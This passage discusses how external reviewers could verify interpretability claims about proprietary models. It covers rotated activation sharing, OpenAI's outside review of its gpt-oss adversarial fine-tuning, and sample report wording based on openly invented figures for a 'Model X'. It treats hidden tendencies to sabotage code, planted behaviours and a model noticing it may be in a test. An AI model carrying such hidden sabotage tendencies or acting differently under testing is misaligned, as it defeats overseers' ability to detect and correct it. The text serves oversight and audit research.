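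The developer could partly disguise the activations before sending them. Suppose it applied a secret rotation Q, which mixes the numbers in every activation in the same way without changing any lengths or angles. The reviewer would receive yQ instead of y, but could still find an equally good map, because

yB = (yQ)(QᵀB)

where Qᵀ reverses the rotation. The reviewer would simply fit QᵀB instead of B, without ever learning Q. This hides what each number originally stood for, but not how many numbers there are. A developer that also wanted to keep that secret could send fewer numbers per activation, though the map would then lose some information.

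For proprietary models, this is only a proposal, and it has two main weaknesses. The reviewer would have to trust that the activations came from the deployed model, unless an enclave had recorded them. The map would also carry over only what the open model can represent. If the deployed model had a hidden tendency unlike anything in the open model, the map might lose it, and the reviewer would see nothing wrong. The approach is therefore more useful for checking something the developer claims to have found than for confirming that there is nothing to find.

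### Reviewing a method without repeating it

Outsiders sometimes lack the resources to repeat a test, even when they can get the weights. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to train them to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to learn how much harm someone else could make them capable of. Few organisations outside the major labs have the expertise and computing infrastructure this required, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

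The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared details of the training and records of the model's test answers, and the reviewers suggested improvements, some of which changed the final training process. OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

A similar review would suit natural language autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train on a large model. Reviewers could ask why the developer chose a particular layer, how many other settings it had tried, and which transcripts it had left out. Mistakes in these choices can ruin a result without showing in a short published summary. Reviewers might also notice a problem just by looking at the examples, as researchers did when they found invented user messages in AuditBench's training data.

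But reviewers of this kind see only what the developer shows them. A methodology review can uncover a bad experiment, but it can't replace running the tool on prompts the developer has never seen. OpenAI's evaluators also sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay them, but says payment never depends on the results. These terms are understandable, but readers of a favourable review should know about them.

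### Wording for a reviewer who had only stand-ins

A reviewer without any of this access can still publish a useful conclusion, as long as it doesn't sound like a verdict on the deployed model. It should name the open models, give the worst result along with the average, and specify which models the method was "validated" on. The following wording uses invented figures for a deployed model called Model X, whose developer had used a natural language autoencoder to look for a hidden tendency to sabotage code.

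The reviewers had no access to the internals of Model X, so they tested the developer's method on six open-weight models from five families, after planting hidden behaviours in some copies of each. The method found the planted behaviour in 84% of cases on average, and in 61% on the model where it did worst. It raised a false alarm on 4% of the copies without a planted behaviour. These results show that the method can work on several kinds of language model, but not how often it would miss a tendency to sabotage code in Model X, which is more capable than the models tested and more often mentions that it might be in a test. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. The reviewers did not examine the autoencoder that the developer trained on Model X, and they could not check its readings. Their results neither confirm nor refute the developer's claim that Model X has no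 such tendency. The most useful further evidence would come from planting similar tendencies in copies of Model X and letting outside reviewers test whether the method finds them.

If the method had failed on the open models, the first two paragraphs would need to change. The reviewers would state which general claim about the method was wrong and how they had made sure the planted behaviours were present. The last paragraph could stay as it is.
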